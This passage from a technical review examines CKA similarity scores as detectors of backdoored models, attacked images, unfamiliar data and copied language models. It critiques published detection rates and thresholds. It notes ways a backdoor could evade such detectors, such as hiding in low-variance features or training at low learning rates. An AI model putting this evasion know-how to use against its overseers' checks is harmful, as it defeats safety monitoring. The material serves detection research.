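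The same researchers produced the opposite error, a low score for two layers that support the same decisions. They took the activations of 10,000 training images in the last layer before the output and found the flat boundaries that best separated the ten classes, with about 91% accuracy. They then moved one whole class in a direction that crossed none of these boundaries. CKA between the original and altered activations fell to about 0 after a short distance, as their theorem on shifts suggests, although one linear classifier could still label both versions with more than 90% accuracy. Moving a single image also lowered the score, but it had to move much farther.

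Davari and colleagues greatly changed the CKA maps of trained networks (the tables of scores between all pairs of layers) while accuracy stayed near 85%.

### Sensitivity and specificity

Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, treated a similarity measure like a diagnostic test, which should respond to changes that affect what a network can do (sensitivity) and not to other changes (specificity). They compared CKA with two other measures. The orthogonal Procrustes distance is the gap that remains after rotating one representation to fit the other as closely as possible. Projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA) is a version of CCA that gives more weight to directions that contribute more to the layer.

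The specificity test used pairs of BERT models, Transformer language models with 12 layers of 768 neurons, that differed only in the random seed of their pretraining. A good measure should place layer 7 of one model closer to layer 7 of the other than to distant layers of its own model. CKA did well, placing layer 7 closer to its counterpart in the other model than to layers 4 and 10 of its own. The Procrustes distance made the distinction only for layers four or five positions away. PWCCA failed because it placed the two seventh layers further apart than layer 7 was from any other layer of its own model.

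For sensitivity, they deleted a layer's principal components one after another, starting with the smallest, and followed the accuracy of a linear classifier that used the layer to judge whether film reviews were positive. They counted a change as detectable once the distance between the original and the reduced layer exceeded the usual distance between two seeds. At the last layer of BERT, the results were as follows:

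| Measure | Components deleted before the change was detectable | Classifier accuracy at that point |
|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | about 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes | about 85% | 70% |
| CKA | 97% | 63% |

The classifier's accuracy was 80% before any deletion, and guessing would give 50%. By the time CKA exceeded the limit, only about 23 of the 768 components remained, and the classifier had lost more than half of its advantage over guessing.

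The reason lies in how CKA weights variance. If one keeps the k largest components of a layer and deletes the rest, the score between the original and the reduced layer is

$$\mathrm{CKA}=\sqrt{\frac{\sum_{i\le k}\lambda_i^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}}$$

where λᵢ is again the variance along the i-th component. Suppose that the variances of 768 components fall off as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. The ten largest then hold only 41% of the total variance, yet keeping those ten alone leaves CKA at 0.97. The Procrustes distance depends on the same expression without the squares, which falls to 0.64.

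Ding and colleagues' limit is close to the threshold a builder would choose by calibrating a detector on independently trained, harmless models. When a detector compares a model with its own earlier checkpoint, random seeds add no variation, so the threshold can be much closer to 1 and the detector can pick up smaller losses.

Ding and colleagues then replaced these two tests with a more general one. They collected networks that differed in known ways, took the best performer on some task as the reference, and tested whether networks that performed worse were also at a greater distance from it. The table gives the rank correlations. A correlation of 1 would mean that ranking the networks by distance gives exactly the same order as ranking them by performance gap.

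| What varied | Performance on | CKA | Procrustes | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT: pretraining seed and layer | matching questions with answers | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.76 |
| BERT: pretraining seed and deleted components | film reviews | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| BERT: fine-tuning seed | misleading sentence pairs | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| BERT: pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | sentences with antonyms | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
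| BERT: pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | sentences with numbers | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| ResNet-14: training seed | corrupted images | 0.04 | 0.06 | – |

The third row is the closest to a detector's task. It covers 100 models that other researchers had fine-tuned from one pretrained BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The models performed about equally on ordinary sentences, but their accuracy on a set of misleading ones ranged from 0 to nearly 60%. Ding and colleagues computed all distances on ordinary sentences, yet these still partly reflected the differences in accuracy on the misleading ones. This is encouraging for finding a harmful behaviour without knowing the inputs that trigger it, but CKA reflected those differences the least well of the three measures.

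The correlations were much lower when the pretraining seed varied as well. Ding and colleagues suggest that a smaller spread in accuracy may be partly responsible, or that variation from two sources is harder to account for. If the second explanation is right, a detector that works on models fine-tuned from the same pretrained model could fail on models that were pretrained separately.

### The ReSi benchmark

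A comparison of three measures on two kinds of network doesn't show how well CKA works elsewhere. *ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024) applied six tests to 24 similarity measures, using 14 architectures and seven datasets of images, text and graphs (sets of linked items, such as papers that cite each other).

The first two tests use ten models that differ only in their training seed, and check whether less similar pairs also differ more in accuracy or in their individual outputs. The next three use groups of five models and check whether pairs from the same group score higher than pairs from different groups. Depending on the test, the groups differ in how many training labels were random, how reliably an artificial shortcut in the training data indicated the right answer, or how heavily the researchers altered the training examples to make the model more robust. The sixth test checks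 whether similarity falls as two layers of one model lie further apart. The first five tests use only the last hidden layer.

Averaged over the tests, CKA ranked first for language, eighth for vision and eleventh for graphs. Jaccard similarity, which counts how many of an input's nearest neighbours are the same in both layers, did best for vision, and measures based on neighbours also did well for graphs.

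CKA's results for one model and dataset from each field show how uneven its performance is:

| Test | Graphs (GraphSAGE) | Language (BERT) | Vision (ResNet-18) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in accuracy | 0.27 | −0.06 | 0.36 |
| Difference in outputs | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.30 |
| Random labels | 0.66 | 0.59 | 1.00 |
| Shortcut | 1.00 | 0.38 | 1.00 |
| Altered training examples | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.90 |
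| Distance between layers | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.87 |

The first two rows and the last are rank correlations. The other three give the area under the precision-recall curve, which measures how well the score distinguishes same-group pairs from all other pairs, with 1 meaning perfect separation. Guessing would give about 0.17 with five groups and 0.44 with two, so BERT's 0.38 in the shortcut test is poor. Measures based on neighbours reached 0.64 on that test, although CKA ranks first for language overall.

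In vision, CKA at the last hidden layer of ResNet-18 perfectly separated networks by how many of their training labels were random. In the early layers of Davari and colleagues' nine-layer network, however, it hardly distinguished a normal network from one that had memorised random labels. The architectures and images also differ, so the comparison isn't exact, but it suggests that a detector's success depends heavily on the layer it is applied to.

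The shortcut test resembles a search for a backdoor, since in both cases the model has learned to respond to a planted feature. However, Klabunde and colleagues compared the models on images and texts containing randomly assigned shortcuts. A user looking for a backdoor usually has no examples of the trigger to put in the probe set, so the two perfect scores are probably too optimistic a guide to backdoor detection.

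### Later results on the same benchmark

Khandait and Gerken (2026), in *From Layers to Networks*, give fuller figures for ordinary CKA alongside their own new measures. Across seven vision architectures trained on the same set of images, the correlation between CKA and differences in accuracy was as follows:

| Architecture | Correlation |
|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.36 |
| ResNet-34 | −0.07 |
| ResNet-101 | 0.16 |
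| VGG-11 | 0.03 |
| VGG-19 | −0.20 |
| ViT-B/32 | −0.26 |
| ViT-L/32 | 0.05 |

The correlations between CKA and differences in accuracy average 0.01. Someone who tested only ResNet-18 would have concluded that CKA reflects accuracy, but would have concluded the reverse from ViT-B/32 alone. Each correlation rests on 45 pairs from just ten models, so much of the spread may be noise. The test is also harsh, because two equally accurate networks can make different mistakes. But CKA tracked differences in outputs only slightly better, with the seven correlations averaging 0.07.

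The evidence is more favourable for language models. Across three architectures, two datasets and the two kinds of difference (accuracy and output probabilities), eleven of the twelve correlations are positive. All twelve range from −0.06 to 0.66.

Khandait and Gerken suspected that a single layer holds too little information about the whole network. They scale each layer's centred Gram matrix and add a constant to every entry, so that no entry is negative and each row sums to 1. Each matrix then describes a random walk, with each row giving the probabilities of stepping from one input to each of the others. They multiply the matrices of several layers to get a single walk for the network, then compare two networks by computing CKA between their products. They call this AD-CKA, after alternating diffusion, the technique of combining random walks in this way.

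On the film reviews, AD-CKA raised the correlation with differences in accuracy from −0.06 to 0.43 for BERT and from 0.48 to 0.58 for SmolLM2, a newer language model. It also improved the two weakest results in Ding and colleagues' language tests, from 0.23 to 0.41 for antonyms and from 0.12 to 0.20 for numbers. But it lowered the film-review correlation for ALBERT, a compact variant of BERT, from 0.66 to 0.14. On the second language dataset, it lowered the correlation for all three models, and two of the correlations fell below zero. Results on graphs were mixed.

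The best choice of layers also varied. For accuracy, Khandait and Gerken combined layers spread over most of BERT but only later layers of SmolLM2. For individual outputs, they used the last few layers of each model. Someone building a detector that combines layers therefore still has to choose which layers to use, and also how many.

### Identifying an architecture

Neuroscientists use CKA to judge which artificial network best resembles a part of the brain. Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023), in *System Identification of Neural Systems*, tested this practice by replacing the brain with a network whose architecture was known. If one of the networks being compared with it has the same architecture, that network should get the highest score.

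The six candidates were three convolutional networks, a recurrent network, a vision Transformer and an MLP-Mixer, which mixes information between image patches without convolution or attention. The matching candidate had the target's architecture but different starting weights, except for the MLP-Mixer, where the researchers had to use the same weights in both. They showed each network 3,200 images of synthetic objects and recorded 3,000 units per target layer to imitate the limited coverage of brain recordings.

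CKA ranked the correct architecture first for every target tested. Linear regression, the usual alternative in neuroscience, gave wrong results at several layers and sometimes identified an ordinary convolutional network as a recurrent one. But some wrong candidates scored close to the correct one under CKA, even when the target was the MLP-Mixer and the correct candidate was an identical copy. The margin grew when Han and colleagues recorded all units of the target layer.

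They expressed the margin as an index, the difference between the correct candidate's score and the average of the others, divided by the sum of the two. If the correct candidate scores 0.8 and the others average 0.6, the index is 0.2/1.4, or 0.14. The index was higher in deeper layers, and higher for photographs and synthetic objects than for images of texture and noise. Photographs collected from the web worked as well as the training images, and often better, so a probe set does not have to come from the training data.

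The result for texture and noise is harder to interpret because that set contained only 135 images, against 3,000 or more in the others. The researchers used ordinary CKA, which gives unrelated layers higher scores when there are fewer images. Two unrelated layers with an effective dimension of 20 would score about 0.15 on 135 images and less than 0.01 on 3,000. The margin may be smaller partly because the wrong candidates scored higher by chance.

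Han and colleagues also tested whether CKA could identify a broad type of architecture when no candidate matched the target exactly. They compared 12 convolutional networks and 14 vision Transformers with two convolutional targets, VGG-13 and ResNet-34, and one Transformer target, ViT-L/16. The scores of the two types overlapped at almost all layers. The difference between the types was not statistically significant at seven layers of ResNet-34, seven of ViT-L/16 and one of VGG-13.

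Architecture affects CKA, but subtracting a fixed amount for each type would not correct for this, because two harmless models of the same type can differ in score as much as two of different types. A threshold for comparing a convolutional network with a Transformer would have to allow for the variation within both groups.

### Changes in individual features

Järve, Khajuria and colleagues (2026) argue in *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training* that CKA cannot show which features two layers share, even where it follows the network's overall development. To follow individual features, they trained a small 12-layer vision Transformer for 300 passes through ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and saved checkpoints along the way. At each layer and checkpoint they trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses the activations as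 a few active features from a list of 960. They then searched for each feature at other layers and checkpoints by checking whether the same images activated it.

Many features changed layer, mostly early in training and towards the input. Where this movement was strongest, features shifted by about 2.5 layers on average. Movement towards deeper layers was rare, peaking at 4% of features. The later layers settled sooner and more firmly than the early ones. Sparse autoencoders can split a feature or fail to find it again, so some of the apparent changes may come from the method.

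CKA can stay close to 1 even when training replaces one of a layer's features. Suppose a layer has 20 uncorrelated features of equal variance, and training replaces one of them with an unrelated feature of the same variance. CKA between the old and new layers is 19/20, or 0.95. If the replaced feature and its successor have only a tenth of the others' variance, CKA is 0.9995. A backdoor that depends on one such low-variance feature would be practically undetectable with CKA.

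Järve and colleagues nevertheless rely on CKA in one place. They expect their findings to apply to larger vision Transformers because earlier work had found high CKA between a small and a larger model. By their own argument, a high CKA score does not show that the two models have the same features.

### Missed detections and false alarms

Davari and colleagues do not reject CKA. They write that some of the harmful transformations they studied are "not necessarily encountered in many applications", and they advise particular caution when nobody knows or controls how a model was produced. This is a fair defence of CKA as a research tool, since a laboratory that trains all its networks the same way can exclude many of these cases. It is less help to someone using CKA as a detector, who often has to examine a downloaded model precisely because its training is unknown.

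A detector that flags low CKA scores between two models will miss changes confined to low-variance directions, including the loss or addition of a single weak feature. It can also miss large differences in training if it uses an early layer. It will raise false alarms when a class or an outlier shifts harmlessly, and when the reference model has a different architecture.

For a detector of copied models, a high CKA score is the warning sign, so a misleadingly high score causes a false alarm. This can happen when the detector compares early layers or when unrelated models share an architecture. In nearly all of Han and colleagues' tests, the best match was a network with the target's architecture that had been trained separately. Shifting a copy's representations can also hide the copying without changing the copy's decisions. Detectors that compare the layers of a single model can raise false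 alarms and miss real changes, because the model's CKA map can change greatly with almost no effect on accuracy.

Davari and colleagues recommend using several similarity measures together, such as CKA and the Procrustes distance. In the deletion test, the Procrustes distance would have detected the damage to BERT when accuracy had fallen to 70%, while CKA detected it only at 63%. But the Procrustes distance is more sensitive to the random seed, so a detector that raises an alarm when either measure crosses its threshold would need its false positive rate measured with both in use.

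## Detection studies: backdoors, attacked inputs and unfamiliar data

The broadest claim for CKA as a detection tool comes from Lie Detector, a method in which a customer orders the same model from two providers and searches for a trigger on which the two models disagree. Wang and colleagues report that it finds backdoors in six architectures, from a small image classifier to models that describe pictures, and they credit CKA with this generality. But the customer gives both providers the same training data, settings and architecture, so the experiments only use CKA to compare models that share an architecture.

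### From two models to a verdict

The search for a trigger uses about 1,000 clean inputs. It adjusts a mask m, which sets how strongly each pixel changes, and a pattern p, which supplies the new content. An image x then becomes

$$x'=m\odot p+(1-m)\odot x$$

where ⊙ means multiplication pixel by pixel. Where the mask is 0 the original pixel stays, and where it is 1 the pattern replaces it. The search tries to push the suspect model towards an attacker's output, to make the two models' fourth layers disagree, and to keep the patch small. One objective combines these aims:

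$$\mathcal{L}(m,p)=\alpha\,(1-\mathrm{CKA})+\beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{OD}}+\lambda\,(\lVert m\rVert_1+\lVert p\rVert_1)$$

The middle term measures how well the patch steers the output, and the last one penalises large patches. Wang and colleagues write that they minimise this sum. Minimising 1 − CKA would make the models' representations more similar, so either α is negative or the printed sign is wrong.

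Small patches can also fool clean networks, so a successful patch doesn't prove that a model has a backdoor. To check, the method trains both models a little further on 10% of the clean data and tries the patch again. This training should weaken a backdoor but not a network's ordinary vulnerability to patches. If the patch's success rate falls by more than 20 percentage points, the method classifies the model as backdoored.

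This verdict does not use a CKA cutoff, so the published detection rates measure how well the 20-point rule works on different architectures, not how well a CKA threshold would.

The rule also misses any backdoor that survives the extra training. The study does not test adaptive attacks, because it assumes that attackers know nothing about the detection method. The assumption therefore does not support Wang and colleagues' claim that it keeps the method robust against such attacks.

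### Detection rates and sample sizes

Wang and colleagues tested Lie Detector on ResNet-18, with 20 clean and 20 backdoored models per attack. They used three attacks on CIFAR-10 and on TinyImageNet, a harder set of photographs. In five of the six combinations of attack and dataset, Lie Detector found every backdoored model without a false positive. In the sixth, an attack with invisible triggers on TinyImageNet, the detection rate was 97.5% and the false positive rate 5%.

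Lie Detector was tested on only 10 clean and 10 backdoored models per attack for CLIP, and the same number for LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images. Its detection rates were 90% to 100% on CLIP, with at most 5% false positives, and 90% to 95% on LLaVA, with at most 10%. On average, it detected 95.0% on CLIP and 91.9% on LLaVA. The best rival, SEER, which searches for an image trigger and a target text together, averaged 93.3% and 81.3%. The differences match the gains of 1.7 and 10.6 points in the version that Wang and colleagues published at NeurIPS 2025. That version also gives a lower gain for ordinary classifiers, 4.4 points instead of 5.4.

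Some of the rates do not fit the stated sample sizes. With 20 backdoored models, a detection rate can only move in steps of 5 percentage points, and with 10 models in steps of 10. A rate of 97.5%, or 39 out of 40, could be overall accuracy on the 20 clean and 20 backdoored models together, but the results for Neural Cleanse, an older detector, contradict that reading. On one attack, the paper lists a detection rate of 30% and a false positive rate of 25% for Neural Cleanse. That false positive rate means it judged 15 of the 20 clean models correctly, so its overall accuracy on the 40 models would be at least 37.5%, above the listed 30%.

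Nearly all the detection rates for ResNet-18, CLIP and LLaVA are multiples of 2.5%, and all the false positive rates are multiples of 5%, as they would be if each row came from 40 verdicts on backdoored models and 20 on clean ones. Perhaps the researchers ran the search several times per model and pooled the verdicts. Repeated verdicts on one model are not independent, so the evidence would still amount to 10 or 20 models of each kind. With no false positives in ten clean models, the true false positive rate could still be about one in four.

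The results also vary between experiments. For CLIP under the BadCLIP attack on the same dataset, one table lists 95% detection with 5% false positives and another lists 90% with none. According to the text, the method reaches 100% detection on all six architectures, but the table beside it lists 90% for CLIP and LLaVA and 80% for MiniGPT-4, another model that combines images and text. That table is still fairly good evidence that the 20-point rule carries over, since the method produced no false positives on any of the six. It can't isolate the effect of architecture, because the attack, dataset and trigger size also change between the classifiers, the CLIP-type models and the models that generate text.

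### How much CKA contributes

An ablation, an experiment that removes part of a method, gives some idea of what the search achieves without the extra training:

| Model | Attack | Detection rate, both versions | False positives, search only | False positives, full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Blended | 100% | 10% | 0% |
| VGG16 | Blended | 100% | 20% | 0% |
| CLIP | BadEncoder | 100% | 20% | 0% |
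| CoCoOp | BadEncoder | 100% | 20% | 0% |
| LLaVA | Shadowcast | 90% | 20% | 0% |
| MiniGPT-4 | Shadowcast | 90% | 30% | 0% |

The search finds as many backdoored models as the full method does, but it wrongly flags 10% to 30% of clean ones. The extra training removes these false alarms. The search also uses the models' outputs, so even the search-only column does not measure CKA alone.

The ablation doesn't include a version without CKA, but Wang and colleagues tried replacing CKA with other similarity measures and report that CKA worked best, especially on LLaVA. They take this as indirect evidence that CKA does not depend on architecture. However, a measure can be the best available for comparing two LLaVA models and still give misleading scores when comparing LLaVA with a model of a different architecture.

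The paper's theoretical case rests on what it calls Theorem 1. This states that when two models are trained independently on the same data, "potentially with different objectives or architectures", the CKA between them is proportional to how consistently they perform on later tasks. The paper gives no proof and no formula for this consistency. It also describes the relationship variously as proportionality, strong correlation and implication, which are three different claims.

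The theorem is false in general. When Davari and colleagues shifted a whole class, CKA fell to about 0, but one linear classifier still worked on both versions. CKA also barely tracked differences in accuracy across the seven vision architectures. A weaker version of the theorem may well hold for the case that matters here, where two models of the same architecture are shown images with a working trigger. If one model switches to the attacker's class and the other doesn't, their late layers will probably differ too.

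CKA's invariance to rotation and scale does not make it independent of architecture, because architectures differ in other ways too, as explained earlier. Wang and colleagues also claim that centring removes the biases due to architecture, but centring only subtracts each neuron's mean. It does not change redundancy, effective dimension or the weighting of features.

### Thresholds from the layer table

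The closest the study comes to a test of a CKA threshold is its list of scores at four layers of ResNet-18 and CLIP. The midpoints below are the simplest threshold that someone could set from one pair of values:

| Layer | ResNet-18, clean | ResNet-18, backdoored | Midpoint | CLIP, clean | CLIP, backdoored | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.974 | 0.945 | 0.960 | 0.891 | 0.863 | 0.877 |
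| 2 | 0.936 | 0.768 | 0.852 | 0.853 | 0.632 | 0.743 |
| 3 | 0.901 | 0.542 | 0.722 | 0.810 | 0.497 | 0.654 |
| 4 | 0.872 | 0.427 | 0.650 | 0.795 | 0.314 | 0.555 |

At layers 3 and 4, a threshold midway between either model's clean and backdoored values also separates those of the other model. At layer 1, neither threshold works on the other model. The ResNet-18 threshold of 0.96 wrongly flags the clean CLIP model, and the CLIP threshold of 0.877 misses the backdoored ResNet-18.

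At layer 2, the threshold transfers in only one direction. The ResNet-18 threshold works on CLIP, though the clean CLIP model scores only 0.001 above it. The CLIP threshold of 0.743 fails on ResNet-18 because the backdoored model scores 0.768 and would pass as clean.

Deeper layers work better here because the gap between clean and backdoored values grows from about 0.03 at layer 1 to more than 0.44 at layer 4, while the difference between the two clean models stays at about 0.08 to 0.09. This is also why Wang and colleagues chose the fourth layer for their search. They based that choice on two architectures that also appear in the main evaluation, so it needs to be confirmed on others.

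Even at layer 4, the error rate depends on how widely the scores vary, which the table omits. The clean CLIP value is 0.145 above the ResNet-18 threshold. If clean CLIP scores followed a normal distribution around 0.795, the threshold would flag about 0.2% of clean models with a standard deviation of 0.05, and about 7% with a standard deviation of 0.10. The table also omits the attack and the number of models behind each value. If the scores come from patches that the search produced, they also depend on how long the search ran and how much weight it gave to CKA.

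### Setting a new threshold for every training job

A second detector for outsourced training estimates the normal range afresh each time, which avoids the problem of an inherited threshold. In *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training*, Jia, Wyllie and colleagues (2025) send the same short stretch of training to several servers, all starting from the same weights, and measure the distance between every pair of returned models. Honest servers should return similar models, so the distances between them cluster tightly, while a backdoored model is at a larger and less predictable distance from the rest.

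With 16 servers, eight of them malicious, there are 120 pairs of models, and in 28 of them both models are clean. The customer doesn't know which pairs these are. The method looks for the group of 28 pairwise distances with the smallest variance, then uses a statistical test to check whether a server's distances fit that group.

Jia and colleagues tested five distances, including linear CKA at the final layer, and all five separated clean pairs from the others. CKA still worked when an attacker trained the backdoor at a low learning rate, so that the weights barely changed, whereas distances between the weights themselves did not. This is more direct evidence for CKA than Lie Detector provides, because here the CKA score itself separates the models. But the main result, one error in 240 verdicts on servers, used another distance, Zest, which compares how models respond to partly masked images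 and does not need access to their activations.

The researchers found no attack designed against CKA, so they could not test it as rigorously as they tested Zest. Davari and colleagues reshaped CKA maps with little loss of accuracy, which suggests that such an attack is possible.

Estimating the range afresh requires tight control over everything else. All the models share an architecture and starting weights, and train for only about five passes through the data. Raising the learning rate tenfold made the clean models drift so far apart that the method could no longer find their cluster. The method also needed about six honest servers to keep its accuracy above 95%, although another outlier test worked with fewer.

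A customer with enough computing power could train the comparison models instead. *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* (Berta, Danner and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical consumer protection authority that orders a model from a provider, knows the training recipe, and trains fewer than 30 clean and deliberately poisoned models of its own. A model's score is its median distance from the clean ones. The authority picks the threshold that gives the largest difference between the true and false positive rates on its own pool. The method does not use CKA, although CKA could serve as the distance measure. The threshold is specific to the dataset, architecture and training recipe, so changing any of them requires a new pool of models.

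### Attacked images

Lemarchant and colleagues looked at CKA between the layers of a single network, because a comparison between two models cannot help someone who has only one and wants to know whether an incoming image has been tampered with. They used 10,000 ImageNet photographs and five vision Transformers. Three had the standard design, and two had an extra first stage that works more like a convolutional network.

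They computed a reference map of CKA between all layers on the clean images, then scored each batch of four images by the total absolute difference between its CKA map and the reference.

Batches of four inputs inflate ordinary CKA scores, a problem the study does not discuss. After centring, four inputs can vary along at most three directions, so the participation ratio of any layer lies between 1 and 3. According to the formula for shuffled inputs, the average chance score of ordinary CKA then lies between 0.33 and 1, whatever the layers contain. A reference computed on thousands of images has almost no such inflation. Clean batches therefore also differ from the reference, and an attack can be detected only if its effect is distinguishable from that difference.

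The scores rarely separated attacked images from clean ones. Lemarchant and colleagues measured how much the histograms of clean and attacked scores overlapped, where 1 means identical. The score summed over all layers separated attacked images even less well than the study's other signals, which included the energy in different image frequencies and the uncertainty of the network's output. When they picked the layers that reacted most, the overlap for one model from each design was still 0.98 or 0.99 under most attacks, and 0.91 to 0.93 under the strongest.

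If both histograms were normal curves of equal width, an overlap of 0.91 would correspond to an AUROC of about 0.73, and a detector with a 5% false positive rate would catch about 22% of attacked batches. At an overlap of 0.99, the AUROC would be 0.58 and the detector would catch 9%. These figures are optimistic because the researchers chose the layers on the same data.

The score also followed the size of the change to the image more closely than the harm it did. The Carlini–Wagner attack, which looks for the smallest change that fools the network, cut one model's accuracy from 81.4% to 24.9%, yet the overlap was 0.99. On a model with the extra first stage, CKA best detected an attack that changed every pixel in one large step and cut accuracy to 30.3%. An attack that used many small steps cut accuracy to 12.5%, but the overlap was 0.98. An attacker would choose the second attack because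 it does more harm and is harder to detect.

The affected layers depended on the model. In the block outputs, changes centred on the seventh block in both the standard model and the model with the extra stage, but in the latter this is only the fifth ordinary Transformer block. Lemarchant and colleagues suggest building a detector for one particular model around such patterns. That would be a reasonable use of CKA, but the detector would not be designed to transfer between architectures.

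### Unfamiliar data

Unaltered data can also be unfamiliar. *Towards out-of-distribution generalization in large-scale astronomical surveys* examined convolutional networks that estimate properties of the universe from simulated maps. The maps came from two groups' simulations, IllustrisTNG and SIMBA, which model the same physics differently. A network that works only on the simulation it was trained on may fail on real observations. Nobody knows the right answers for those, so a warning signal that needs no labels would be valuable.

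A network trained on gas temperature maps from the IllustrisTNG simulation estimated two cosmological parameters with R² values of 0.99 and 0.98 on new maps from the same simulation, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. On maps from SIMBA, another simulation, the values fell to 0.16 and −10.61, the latter meaning squared errors more than eleven times those of guessing the average. A network trained on SIMBA maps of total matter kept its R² values of 0.99 and 0.98 on IllustrisTNG maps.

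The researchers computed CKA between all layers on 50 maps from each set. In the network that failed, similarity between layers was much higher on unfamiliar maps than on familiar ones, as if the later layers were adding little. In the network that succeeded, the pattern of similarity looked much the same on both sets. High similarity is therefore the warning sign here, unlike in Lie Detector, which treats disagreement between two models as suspicious.

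The study compares only two cases, and they differ in several ways. One network was trained on temperature maps and the other on matter maps, the training maps came from different simulations, and the matter maps seemed to change less between simulations. The high similarity may also have a simpler cause. If the SIMBA temperature maps vary mainly in one strong feature, such as overall intensity, that feature could dominate the Gram matrix at every layer and raise CKA between layers whether or not the estimates are wrong. The study sets no threshold and reports no error rates, so using CKA as a detector here remains a hypothesis.

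In *Seeing Abnormal from Normal*, Hasko, Saluja and colleagues (2026) made a larger comparison using medical images, but they used a score other than centred kernel alignment for detection. They studied nearly 16,000 images of glomeruli, the kidney's filtering units, from two institutions. They used a single network that had been trained in other work to outline normal kidney structures, and did not train it further.

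To find abnormal glomeruli, one study summarised each image by 256 numbers from one layer and computed the image's Mahalanobis distance from the normal images. This is the distance from the normal images' average, adjusted for how much the numbers normally vary and how they vary together. The method gave an AUROC of 0.926 over all seven kinds of abnormality. The study had no separate data for choosing the layer, so this figure may be somewhat too high.

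Hasko and colleagues used CKA to describe how the abnormal images differed. The rows of each representation were 1,024 positions within one image, whereas in other studies each row is a different image. They could therefore compute CKA between layers for a single glomerulus, which Lemarchant and colleagues could not do for a single photograph. Hasko and colleagues averaged the resulting maps for each abnormality and subtracted the average map for normal glomeruli from the same institution.

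The largest change was +0.187, between two layers in the first half of the network, for completely scarred glomeruli. For partial scarring, no pair of layers changed by more than 0.042. The Mahalanobis distance also failed on partial scarring, with an AUROC of 0.498, which is no better than guessing. The two methods may share a weakness, since a small scar affects few positions in the image.

CKA did show a difference between two forms of complete scarring that the distance detected equally well, with AUROCs of 0.964 and 0.965. One form mainly changed the relations among layers in the middle and deep parts of the network's first half, while the other mainly changed the relations among layers in its second half. But these results are averages over hundreds or thousands of images. An average rise of 0.187 does not show how much normal and abnormal images overlap, and the study does not report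 how well the CKA values of individual images separate them. The images of each abnormality also come from only one institution, so some of the differences between patterns may reflect the slides and scanners.

### What changed and what counted as an alarm

The studies differ so much in design that their results cannot simply be added up:

| Study | Comparison | Varied | Held fixed | Sign of trouble |
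|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | two models | architecture, task, data and attack, often together | architecture within each pair | low CKA in the search; the verdict uses other evidence |
| Jia and colleagues, CKA test | several models | attack and its learning rate | architecture, starting weights, final layer | distance outside the clean cluster |
| Lemarchant and colleagues | layers of one model | attack, five Transformers | image collection, batch size | change in either direction |
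| *Towards out-of-distribution generalization in large-scale astronomical surveys* | layers of one model | type of map and simulation, together | number of maps, task | high CKA |
| Hasko and colleagues | layers of one model | abnormality and, partly, institution | network | none; the largest reported changes were rises |

The three studies of single models each measure change against the same network's behaviour on normal data. This accounts for some differences in architecture, such as the regular grid in the CKA maps of residual networks, but it doesn't determine how large a change should raise an alarm. Because Lemarchant and colleagues used absolute differences, their totals can't be used to tell whether attacked images make layers more alike, as the unfamiliar temperature maps did, or less. A detector that checks for change in only one direction could miss problems that cause the opposite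 change.

None of the five studies set a CKA threshold on one model and then measured its error rates on another, but two studies of other backdoor scores ran tests of this kind. One of them, *HalluProbe* (2026), looks for backdoors in models that combine images and text by analysing their hallucinations, the things they describe that are not in the picture. It set a threshold on one combination of model and attack and applied it to others. For one of the attacks, the best thresholds on three models were 0.023, 0.025 and 0.026. Across six pairings of calibration and target attacks on one model, accuracy ranged from 89.6% to 97.9%. *HalluProbe* attributes this stability to the wide gap between clean and backdoored scores. A wide gap is also the reason to prefer layer 4 to layer 1 in the CKA table.

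*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) shows how a harmless change in training can undo such a result. Its detector caught every backdoor in the study, with the threshold set at the highest score among clean models held out from building the detector. But two clean models later trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate scored 1.06 and 1.05 times the threshold, so both were false positives. The published false positive rate had come entirely from models trained with one recipe. A low learning rate can also hide a real backdoor. When Jia and colleagues trained backdoored models at a hundredth of the normal rate, half of them escaped the fixed threshold of Neural Cleanse.

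The margin between backdoored models' scores and the detection threshold also shrank on other language models, even where no clean model exceeded the threshold. On SmolLM2, the model used to develop the method, backdoored models scored between 2.2 and 12.3 times the threshold. The range was 1.96 to 6.95 on GPT-2. On Qwen, where the threshold came from a single clean model, it was 1.34 to 4.52.

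## Provenance: a single-layer detector tested on other model families

Researchers have tested a fixed CKA threshold across model families for detecting copied language models, but not for detecting backdoors or unfamiliar inputs. Zhang and colleagues developed the detector REEF, published in October 2024, through experiments with a single source model, Llama-2-7B. In October 2026, Tang and colleagues applied it to seven other model families, using the same layer, the same dataset and one fixed threshold.

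REEF addresses disputes in which a developer publishes a model's weights under a licence and another company retrains the model a little and presents it as its own. An investigator who can run both models feeds them the same texts and compares their activations.

### One source model, one layer

Zhang and colleagues first trained classifiers on the activations at layer 18 of 32 in Llama-2-7B to tell true from false answers in TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. The classifiers were right about 80% of the time on models derived from Llama-2-7B, but only about half the time, no better than guessing, on unrelated ones. However, a classifier needs a fixed number of neurons in a fixed order, so it cannot handle a copy with narrower layers, and a copier can defeat it by reordering the neurons. CKA can compare layers of different widths, and reordering the neurons doesn't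 change its result.

On 200 TruthfulQA items, derived models scored 0.9973 against Llama-2-7B at layer 18, while unrelated models, including Mistral-7B, Qwen1.5-7B and Baichuan2-7B, scored 0.2223. The researchers concluded that one layer is enough and used layer 18 from then on. The averages over their maps of all layers were almost as far apart, at 0.9585 and 0.2361, so the choice of layer mattered little for this source model.

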